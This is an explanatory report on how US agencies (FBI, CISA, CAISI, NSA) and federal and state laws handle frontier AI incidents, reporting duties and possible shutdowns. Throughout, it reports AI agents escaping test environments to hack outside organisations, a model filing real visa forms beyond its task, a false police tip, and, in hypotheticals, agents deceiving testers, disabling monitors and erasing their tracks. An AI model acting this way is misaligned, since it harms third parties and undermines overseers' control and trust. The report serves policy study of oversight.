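# Which United States agency would respond to a frontier AI incident or dangerous capability finding

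## What counts as an AI incident, and how federal agencies divide a response

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. When one of these models causes harm, or when testing shows that it could, several US government agencies each handle only part of the response. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates break-ins to computer systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victims recover. Testing centers in the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) examine the models, and a changing set of White House offices tries to coordinate the rest.

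The division of responsibility among federal agencies is recent and unsettled. A mid-2026 overview from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, is titled *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* It has eleven headings, and the White House heading alone covers six offices and a group of outside advisers. The Treasury Department had almost no part in AI policy at the start of 2026, but by June the president had put it in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to oversee the executive branch's response to new cyber problems, but Lawfare found it unclear whether that office was driving the government's response to the most serious AI cyber risk of 2026.

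### The agencies and their names

Several of the names changed in 2025 and 2026. President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, described NASA's rush to comply. Federal documents from autumn 2026 therefore use "SI agents" and "SI incidents" where earlier ones used "AI".

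- CAISI, a center within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs cyber defense for most civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.
- The FBI, part of the Justice Department, investigates computer intrusions and enforces the laws against them.
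- The NSA, the military's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, houses an AI Security Center that it renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center in 2026.
- The Department of Defense, now styled the Department of War, contains the NSA and defends its own networks.
- The Energy Department oversees 17 national laboratories, among them the nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

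CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when, according to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since autumn 2026 its official name, as given on its NIST web page, has been the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The administration plans to have three senior CAISI officials work from the White House under its science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

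### Incidents, capability findings and misalignment warnings

People use "AI incident" for anything alarming that involves a model. Three kinds of event need to be distinguished because they leave different evidence and concern different agencies.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, breaks into a system or takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can carry out long tasks by itself, and the agent breaks into another company's server. The other company is a victim, and there is probably evidence to preserve, such as logs, and a vulnerability to fix.

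A dangerous capability finding is evidence from testing or research that a model could enable serious harm, before any harm has occurred. The standard example is Anthropic's model Mythos, announced in April 2026. Horizon recounts that Mythos's hacking ability led Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to convene the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. He called the model's capabilities a "step function change". The meeting was about what people could do with Mythos, or with the next model like it, and did not depend on a bank having been breached.

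A misalignment warning is evidence that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, researchers might find that a model gives its testers false accounts of what it did during a task. In that case nobody has been harmed and the model may have no new dangerous skill, but there is less reason to trust its other test results.

One model can produce all three, and the boundaries between them are not always clear. A model that misleads its testers gives grounds for a warning, but if it also disables the software that monitors it, the developer has an incident, even if this happens inside a laboratory.

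Federal officials had started to sort these cases before the autumn. The administration's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response doctrine and gave NIST the lead in bringing it into standards and response frameworks. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident," somebody attacks the AI system by stealing a model, poisoning its training data or feeding it hostile inputs. In an "AI-induced incident," the system's development, use or malfunction has caused harm. Examples of the second category include a criminal using a model to help create a bioweapon, a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in the way its success is measured. Researchers often treat reward hacking as a symptom of misalignment. But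 the working definition requires that harm has already happened, so a capability finding like the one about Mythos falls outside both categories, as does a warning from a test in which nothing went wrong.

### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, whose definition of an incident drops the requirement of harm. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and advises them on when to notify the government. Its central term is the "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge of it. Such an incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even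 if no one outside the organization is affected.

An action is "uninstructed" here only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the hijacking is not primarily a control incident. Under Raunak and Cihon's scheme, it would be an attack on an AI system.

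An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one. An escape attempt that failed only because a server was offline would probably qualify. So would a case where a test agent had working passwords to a live customer database but never used them.

A control incident is not always a cybersecurity incident, and the difference matters for who responds. NIST, NSA and CISA explain in a footnote that a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or the information on it, while a control incident is defined by its source, an AI system. An incident is both when an agent breaks into somebody's network. It is only a control incident when an agent moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes financial transactions without authorization. For example, an agent with legitimate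 access to a company's bank account could send money to the wrong place without hacking anything.

The agencies also do not yet have a common way to grade control incidents. They ask each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. The government already has a shared severity scale for conventional cyber incidents, and uses an incident's rating to decide how much of the federal response system to activate.

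### How the government divides a major cyber incident

That system dates from July 26, 2016, when President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41). The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the information on them, or infrastructure they control. A "significant" cyber incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

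Federal agencies then work along separate lines at the same time, each with a lead agency, meaning the one formally responsible for coordinating that part. A useful comparison is a burglary at which the police look for the burglar while a locksmith repairs the door. The companion document, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, fills in the detail. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision, sets out the four lines this way:

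| Line of effort | What it involves | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Collecting evidence, identifying who or what caused the incident, stopping it | Justice Department, through the FBI and the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force |
| Asset response | Helping victims protect and restore their systems, finding others at risk | CISA |
| Intelligence support | Analyzing the wider threat and filling gaps in knowledge | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center |
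| Affected entity response | Keeping operations going, meeting legal duties, dealing with staff and the press | The affected organization itself |

Military and intelligence networks are exceptions. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the Secretary of Defense manages both threat and asset response on the Pentagon's networks, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same on the intelligence agencies' networks. When the victim is a private company, the government normally stays out of the company's own response but keeps itself informed.

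For a significant incident, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that brings the lead agencies together and can include companies. The National Security Council's senior committees, or the Cyber Response Group that supports them, can order one. Two or more of the agencies that usually take part in the Cyber Response Group can also request one. The agencies must form one when a significant incident affects critical infrastructure operators that the Secretary of Homeland Security has listed because a cyber incident there could reasonably have catastrophic regional or national effects. Under CISA's draft plan, an incident counts as significant at level 3 or above on the government's severity scale, but agencies may use some of this structure at level 2.

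An AI agent's break-in at a hospital or a pipeline would fit this system fairly easily, but other frontier AI events fit badly. The misdirected payment may never qualify as a cyber incident, because no system's security was in danger. The directive allows a vulnerability in an information system to count as a cyber incident, so a flaw that Mythos discovers in a bank's software could qualify, but a capability finding that the model can discover thousands more could not. A misalignment warning from a laboratory test also fits badly, because it endangers no network.

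The White House gave threat response to the Justice Department in 2016 because significant incidents "often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". But a control incident, by definition, has no hostile state or criminal directing it. The developer holds the evidence, and it may be willing to help but also has the most to lose. The agencies best placed to interpret that evidence are not guaranteed a seat in the group coordinating the response. The Commerce Department belongs to the Cyber Response Group, but a coordination group normally consists of the lead agencies and those responsible for the affected sectors, so CAISI, which did not exist in 2016, would have to be invited.

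### Whether the directive and the plan still apply

PPD-41 appears to be still in force but under review. In August 2025, the think tank FDD (2025) described it as governing federal responses to cyber incidents and urged the White House to rewrite it because those responses were too slow. Four months later, Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported, citing four people familiar with the plans, that the administration would re-examine the directive, including its lead agencies. No replacement is publicly known. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, issued in 2026, rescinded two older policies on the security of military and intelligence systems, but not PPD-41.

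The last completed National Cyber Incident Response Plan appears to be the 2016 original, which is now ten years old. CISA promised in its *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) to finish an update by the end of 2024. It released a draft that December and took public comments until February 14, 2025. In August 2025 its web page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered only the draft and the 2016 original. Finishing the update would not have closed the gap for AI, because the draft covers only the cyber component of an incident and leaves other consequences to other procedures.

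The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, one of the named lead agencies, may barely exist. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was cutting it back; ODNI's *Fact Sheet* calls the center redundant and puts the saving at about $10 million a year. Defense One (2025) reported this as a decision to end the center, which officials considered critical for sharing cyber intelligence across the government. Yet in July 2026 the center's web page, ODNI's *CTIIC*, still presented it as the lead federal agency for intelligence support. The page is decent evidence that the 2016 division of labor still formally applies, but it doesn't show how many analysts would be available in an incident.

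### Powers to compel and voluntary arrangements

Being the lead agency does not give an agency power over a company. A power to compel is legal authority to order somebody to do something, with consequences for refusing, whereas a company can decline or leave a voluntary arrangement. PPD-41 created no new power to compel. The White House stated that the directive neither alters nor limits any agency's existing authorities. If the president withdrew it, the FBI could still investigate crimes and CISA could still help victims, but they would no longer have an agreed order in which to do so.

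Most of the government's measures specifically for frontier AI are voluntary, including CAISI's testing agreements and the October 2026 key practices. Under a June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities, but developers choose whether to share a model with the government before release. The NSA center's work on protecting AI companies from theft also depends on what Horizon describes as partnerships with willing companies.

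Most of the binding powers predate frontier AI and have other purposes. CISA can issue directives to civilian federal agencies, such as an order to patch their computers, but these directives do not bind AI developers. The FBI can enforce criminal law if there is a crime. The Commerce Department administers export controls, and in June 2026 it used them to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. It had previously applied them mainly to chips and chipmaking machines. A developer may therefore deal with one part of Commerce that can only request a model and another that can limit who receives it.

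## Reporting an incident: whom a developer must or may tell

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a frontier AI developer to report an incident simply because its model caused it. The developer may report voluntarily to any of several federal offices that would like to hear from it. Binding duties come from the terms of federal contracts, statutes in California and New York, and a law for critical infrastructure operators that is not yet in force.

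NIST's slides from its May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. For frontier AI, the federal government has a fair amount of information sharing but very little incident reporting.

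### Voluntary federal channels

A developer looking for federal instructions would probably start with the October 2026 key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. Three of the ten practices cover reporting, the last of five stages: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly. Companies that only deploy highly capable agents may use the practices too. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance opens channels to all three agencies for both control incidents and near-misses. No rule requires a developer to report to any of them.

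A useful report depends on preparation. Developers should set their own severity criteria and rehearse reporting in drills. They should also give outsiders a way to contact them, because the victim may notice a rogue agent before its developer does. Developers should keep logs that an agent cannot alter, reconstruct what the agent did, and look for the root cause. Hoefer notes that this is much more work than emailing the federal government.

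The agencies have described reportable incidents in two slightly different ways. Under the joint document, a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the organization. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes such incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, and gives unsanctioned network activity, data theft and system compromise as examples. A developer that read only the press release might conclude that an escape confined to its own servers was not worth reporting. The joint document is the better guide because it contains the definition.

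The White House has used stronger language. In early October 2026, according to Hoefer, its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must report any incident with their models at once and repair the damage promptly. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The three agencies published their key practices the next day. The task force's announcement is closer to a warning than a legal requirement, because a task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. But developers now have instructions from both the task force and the three agencies, and Michael's process may not send reports to the same three agencies.

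Disclosures by Anthropic prompted the White House statement, and they show how the voluntary system works. Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and the public learned of it in October.

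CISA has an older channel. In January 2025 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments, published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which gives companies checklists of what to send CISA when they report an incident or a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. The playbook grew out of two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through a simulated emergency. The first, at Microsoft's offices in June 2024, helped them identify how AI incidents differ from others. In the second, at the data company Scale AI that September, they worked through an AI cybersecurity incident in the financial sector.

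The playbook is voluntary and relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect the information companies send, for example from public disclosure. Congress let that act lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only for a short period, so company lawyers have less reason to rely on it when deciding how much to share. The playbook also focuses on cybersecurity, so it largely excludes incidents such as an AI agent sending money to the wrong account.

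CISA also takes reports through a general online form. In November 2026 the agency added detail to the form on attackers' techniques, drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of such techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). It also cut duplicate questions and tried to make related attacks easier to spot (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The ATT&CK categories suit an AI agent that steals a password and moves through a network, because its methods resemble a human intruder's.

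The FBI accepts reports from anyone through its field offices and its online Internet Crime Complaint Center. On December 1, 2026, its director, Kash Patel, promoted a six-step program called Countershift, which is meant partly to streamline the reporting of intrusions (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The day before, CISA had issued an alert about criminals using AI agents to attack more targets at greater speed. A hacked company seems more likely to use the program than a developer whose own model did the hacking, because that developer would be giving evidence about itself to a law enforcement agency.

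CAISI's agreements with developers are the channel most specific to frontier AI, but they concern testing. When the center announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, it said they covered access to new models before and after release and joint safety research. The announcement set no deadline for reporting incidents to the center.

### The critical infrastructure reporting law

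The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, comes closest to creating a general federal duty to report. Covered organizations will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

These requirements do not bind anyone yet because they take effect only once CISA completes its rules. The agency published a proposal in April 2024. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA then missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026, and that in July the government set a new target of September 2026. The final rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10, according to Mascellino.

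The proposal covers any organization in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business. Separate criteria cover certain kinds of organization, such as hospitals and communications providers. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the proposal would probably cover the largest AI developers.

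The duty to report falls on the organization that experiences the incident, so a covered developer does not have to report everything its models do. If a developer's agent breaks into another company, that company reports. The developer reports only if its own systems also suffered a substantial incident, which can happen. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

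Under the 2024 proposal, an incident is substantial if it causes a serious loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affects the safety of operations, or disrupts the organization's ability to do business. Some intrusions through a supplier or a cloud provider also count. CISA wrote that an incident with these effects qualifies regardless of its cause, so the 72-hour reporting period would begin even if the victim did not yet know whether a criminal, a foreign government or a laboratory's runaway test was responsible.

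An organization that ignores the duty could face a subpoena from CISA and then a referral to the Justice Department, which can go to court. Federal contractors could also lose their eligibility for contracts. If an organization does report, the government may not release its report under the Freedom of Information Act or use it as evidence in enforcement actions. Balonis pointed out that this protection does not cover the underlying incident, so an investigator who finds the same facts elsewhere can still use them. Under the proposal, organizations would also have to keep logs, communications and other records of the incident for two years.

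Some developers must report incidents because they are government contractors. A standard contract clause requires defense contractors to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon, and about 72,000 of them would also fall under CIRCIA. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, reported in October that similar rules for contractors across the civilian government are close to completion and will require them to report breaches within 72 hours. The rules protect "controlled unclassified information", which is government data that is sensitive but not classified. A developer that sells a model to an agency might therefore have to report an AI agent's intrusion into a server holding such data, but not its intrusion into a stranger's website.

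### State duties in California and New York

California is the first place to require a company to report incidents because it develops frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs exceed. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also manages the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, within 15 days of discovering it.

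If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority appropriate to the emergency, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That could be a federal agency, but the statute does not name one.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and it matters more than the deadlines. It has four parts:

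- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

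In the law, "catastrophic" refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, through conduct such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report but do not face that penalty. Large developers must also send the emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

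New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will add a shorter deadline from January 1, 2027. Under the version that Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed on when she signed it in December 2025, large developers must report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Hochul presented the law as building on California's framework, so an event that falls outside one state's definition may well fall outside the other's, though the wording needs checking case by case.

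The federal government may try to remove both duties. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the duties stand unless Congress or a court displaces them. California's emergency office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent if its incident-reporting standards are at least as strict, and a developer may then comply with that instead. A developer that chooses this option but fails to meet the federal standard violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could gain some legal force in California.

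### An example: a break-in at a hospital supplier

Suppose a large California developer is testing an agent's hacking skills. At nine on a Monday morning, the agent gets out of its test environment, hacks into a company that makes hospital infusion pumps and disables its ordering system. The developer's staff notice within the hour, stop the agent and call the company at noon. There have been no injuries or ransom demands.

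The table assumes that CISA's final rule resembles the 2024 proposal, which covers makers of this kind of medical device.

| Time | Hospital supplier (the victim) | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Tuesday) | No report, because it has paid no ransom | No report, unless the event meets California's definition and puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury; then it tells the police or another suitable authority |
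| 72 hours (Thursday) | No CIRCIA report today; once the final rule is in force, a report to CISA by noon | No CIRCIA report about the supplier's systems; from January 2027, a report to New York if the event meets that state's definition |
| 15 days (Tuesday, two weeks later) | No further report under these laws | A report to California's emergency office, if the event meets the state's definition |

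On these facts, the developer probably doesn't have to report to anyone at any of the three deadlines. An agent has broken into a medical company and stopped it from doing business, but no one has died or been injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not obviously deceive its developer. If CIRCIA were in force, the supplier alone would have a federal duty to report, though its sole involvement was having a server the agent could reach.

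A small change in the facts could require the developer to report. If a hospital runs short of pumps and a patient is injured, the developer may have lost control of a model in a way that caused bodily injury, which California counts as a critical safety incident. The 15-day reporting deadline would then apply, and the 24-hour deadline would also apply if more patients were in danger. Both would apply even if lawyers were still arguing over whether the agent or the hospital's low stock of pumps caused the injury.

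The supplier's reporting deadline also depends on the developer. The time starts to run when the supplier reasonably believes that it has had a substantial incident. In this case it formed that belief at noon, because the developer telephoned. None of the laws in the table requires the developer to make that call, though coordinating with affected parties is the eighth of the voluntary key practices. Without the call, the supplier might have spent days looking for a fault in its software while no one faced a deadline.

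CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would let a third party submit a report for an organization required to file one. Once the two companies are in touch, the developer, which has the agent's logs, could therefore file for the supplier, though the supplier would still be liable if the report never arrived. Other rules may also apply to the supplier. If it holds patient records on a hospital's behalf and the agent opened them, federal health privacy rules give it no more than 60 days to tell the hospital.

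### The same escape without an outside victim

Now suppose the agent escapes its test environment and spreads through the developer's own network, but a firewall stops it before it reaches the internet. The supplier never hears of it and no longer has a duty to report to CISA, and any duty under the health privacy rules no longer applies. No patient is injured, so the most likely ground for a report to California is also absent.

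A few duties might still apply. If the agent disrupted the developer's own systems badly enough to cause a substantial incident, the developer, as the victim, might have to report it to CISA under CIRCIA. If the agent reached a server holding sensitive government data, the terms of a federal contract could apply. The fourth part of California's definition can also still apply, because it can cover deceiving a developer to get around its controls even without any injury.

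That fourth part is the only place in these laws where something close to a misalignment warning can trigger a mandatory report. It applies only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has increased that much. In this example, the developer had designed a test of hacking, and an agent that erased its tracks was arguably doing something the test was not meant to elicit. A cautious developer would report it, but a less cautious one could say that concealment is part of hacking and that testers should expect it.

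Very little changes for the voluntary channels. This is still a control incident, and if the developer had caught the agent one step earlier, it would have been a near-miss, which the agencies would also like to hear about. The federal government therefore depends on developers' goodwill to learn of the events that could give it early notice, before an agent reaches a hospital supplier.

### Whether to require more reports

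One argument for requiring more reports is that little is known about past incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organizations and websites. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of these companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. The known cases are largely those that a developer noticed and chose to disclose or that a victim discovered. They are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how often agents escape, and a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

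Speed is the other main argument. If an agent is still active on other people's networks, a report two weeks later comes too late to help contain it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not make developers discover incidents sooner. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so a 24-hour rule would have shortened only the last part. A duty to monitor agents properly might have helped more. Chris Painter, the president of the testing organization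 METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, rather than from models outwitting the people overseeing them. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime. The cause of the failures affects what a report should contain. Regulators need to know about the servers if misconfiguration is the main problem, but they also need a record of what the agent was trying to do if the models' own behavior is a growing part of it. Officials will find it hard to tell which is true without collecting both.

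The opposing case rests on experience with ordinary cyber incidents. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, points out that the federal government has counted 22 agencies with their own reporting requirements, using 13 forms and 10 websites, and that only three accept another agency's form. State breach laws and foreign rules add further requirements, including a six-hour deadline in India. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's account of what a Government Accountability Office panel heard, a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The people filling in the forms are often also trying to restore service.

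National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The act also creates a council, chaired by the Department of Homeland Security, to reconcile overlapping federal requirements. But the council covers cyber incidents, and it is not clear that it would address overlap between a CISA form, a notice to California's emergency office and whatever process Michael designs at the Pentagon.

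The burden argument is weaker for frontier developers than for utilities, because developers are few, comparatively rich, and currently have almost no mandatory reports about their models that a new one would duplicate. The argument is stronger for the hospital supplier, which may have a handful of security staff and would have to report to CISA an incident that someone else caused. The supplier's burden is a reason to place any new duty on developers, but a weak reason to have no duty at all.

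Liability is harder to deal with. A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer observes that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone preventing the next incident. A company that expects this will ask its lawyers to write the report, and engineers who read it will learn less. CIRCIA addresses the problem by limiting the disclosure of reports and their use in enforcement, but a developer that reports an agent's escape under the October key practices cannot assume it has the same protection.

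Healey argues that governments will not harmonize their requirements until they decide what each report is for, because the purpose should set both the deadline and the questions. Applied to AI agents, his argument suggests at least two reports. Officials trying to stop an agent that is still loose need to know within hours where it has been, which credentials it holds and whom to call. Researchers trying to prevent the next escape can wait weeks, but they need logs, a root cause and an honest account of which safeguards failed. California's 15-day deadline is too late for the officials and rather early for the researchers. Even the shared federal vocabulary of October 2026 does not settle who is responsible for what. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the report from its May workshop, still listed incident sharing and the division of responsibilities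 among developers, deployers and users as future work.

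## Investigating and containing an incident: the FBI and CISA

The FBI can force a developer to hand over evidence of a break-in, but only when it is investigating a crime. CISA can get involved even if no crime is suspected, but outside the civilian federal agencies it can help only those who accept its help. Neither agency has the authority on its own to order a private company to switch off a model. An investigation of a runaway AI agent therefore depends heavily on the victim and the developer, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

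### What the FBI can do

The FBI leads threat response. Justice Department guidelines let its agents look into a possible threat before they have evidence of a particular crime, and a victim can voluntarily give them its logs.

A developer may be less willing to share. Prosecutors can issue a grand jury subpoena for documents and testimony without a judge's prior approval. With a search warrant, agents can copy the material themselves, but a judge must first find probable cause to believe that it contains evidence of a crime. The company holding the evidence doesn't have to be a suspect. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper's office for photographs of a violent protest, although nobody suspected the newspaper of wrongdoing.

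Logs can be deleted before investigators obtain a court order or other legal process. Under the Stored Communications Act, investigators can require a provider of communications or remote computing services to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. Congress wrote the provision for email and cloud accounts, and it is unclear whether it covers a developer's records of its own internal tests. The obstruction laws are broader, and anyone who destroys records to impede a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison.

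The FBI can sometimes clean up victims' computers too. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas issued a warrant that let it delete backdoors hackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft email servers, without asking the owners. A similar warrant could let the FBI remove whatever an AI agent had left on other people's computers. Removing it would not stop the agent, because the model normally runs on computers that the developer owns or rents.

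### What CISA can do

CISA leads asset response. On request, it gives private companies technical help, such as tracing where an intruder has been, and the victim can end that help at any time. CISA also publishes alerts describing what other organizations should look for. Its one power to compel that is already in force is narrow. Since 2021, it has been able to subpoena internet providers for the names of customers whose equipment is related to critical infrastructure and has a dangerous flaw, so that it can warn them.

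Civilian federal agencies have less choice, because CISA's directives bind them. In December 2020, after Russian hackers had tampered with SolarWinds network software, CISA ordered these agencies to disconnect the affected copies immediately. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had used the same kind of power to make them remove antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Kaspersky could still sell to other American customers until the Commerce Department banned those sales in 2024.

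CISA could probably take an AI model off civilian agencies' networks in the same way. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and private customers could keep using it, and the developer could keep running it.

Former officials and security experts interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) thought an AI agent could also get into an agency's network without authorization. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, suggested that an incident might begin with an authorized security test that went wrong. Ellen Boehm of Keyfactor estimated a 70% chance of a comparable federal incident. Her estimate is a guess with no stated time frame, and she, like several others interviewed, works for a company that sells security products.

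The same experts mostly thought that existing defenses still apply, because an agent steals passwords and moves between connected systems much as a human hacker does. The main difference is that it works faster and doesn't get tired. If the agent finishes before anyone has read CISA's directive, an agency could follow it fully and still be too late.

### Whether either agency could order a shutdown

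If the developer in the earlier example refused to stop the agent that broke into a maker of hospital infusion pumps, CISA could advise the company to disconnect its servers and could warn hospitals, but it could not give the developer an order. The FBI would have to go to court, where several legal tools come close to what it needs.

Under the federal hacking law, the government can seize property used to commit a computer crime. Seizing the servers would stop the model from running on them, but agents would need probable cause to believe a crime had occurred, and they would need to find the right machines. A large model may run on thousands of chips, some in a cloud company's data center alongside other customers' work, and the developer may have copies elsewhere.

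The Justice Department can also ask a court to halt a continuing fraud or illegal wiretapping. It used both powers in 2011 against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. The court let the government replace the criminals' control servers with its own, which then sent the malicious software a command to stop running. This is probably the closest precedent for a court-ordered shutdown of software that is still doing harm. But the fraud statute the department used does not list computer hacking, so an AI agent that broke into computers without defrauding or eavesdropping on anyone might fall outside both powers. The hacking law provides for injunctions, but in lawsuits brought by victims.

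A third possibility is the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets a court order a company to help carry out another valid order, such as a warrant. The FBI tried to use it in 2016 to make Apple unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then dropped the case after finding another way in. A judge could perhaps use the act to order a cloud company to isolate the servers named in a warrant, but the warrant itself would need a separate legal basis.

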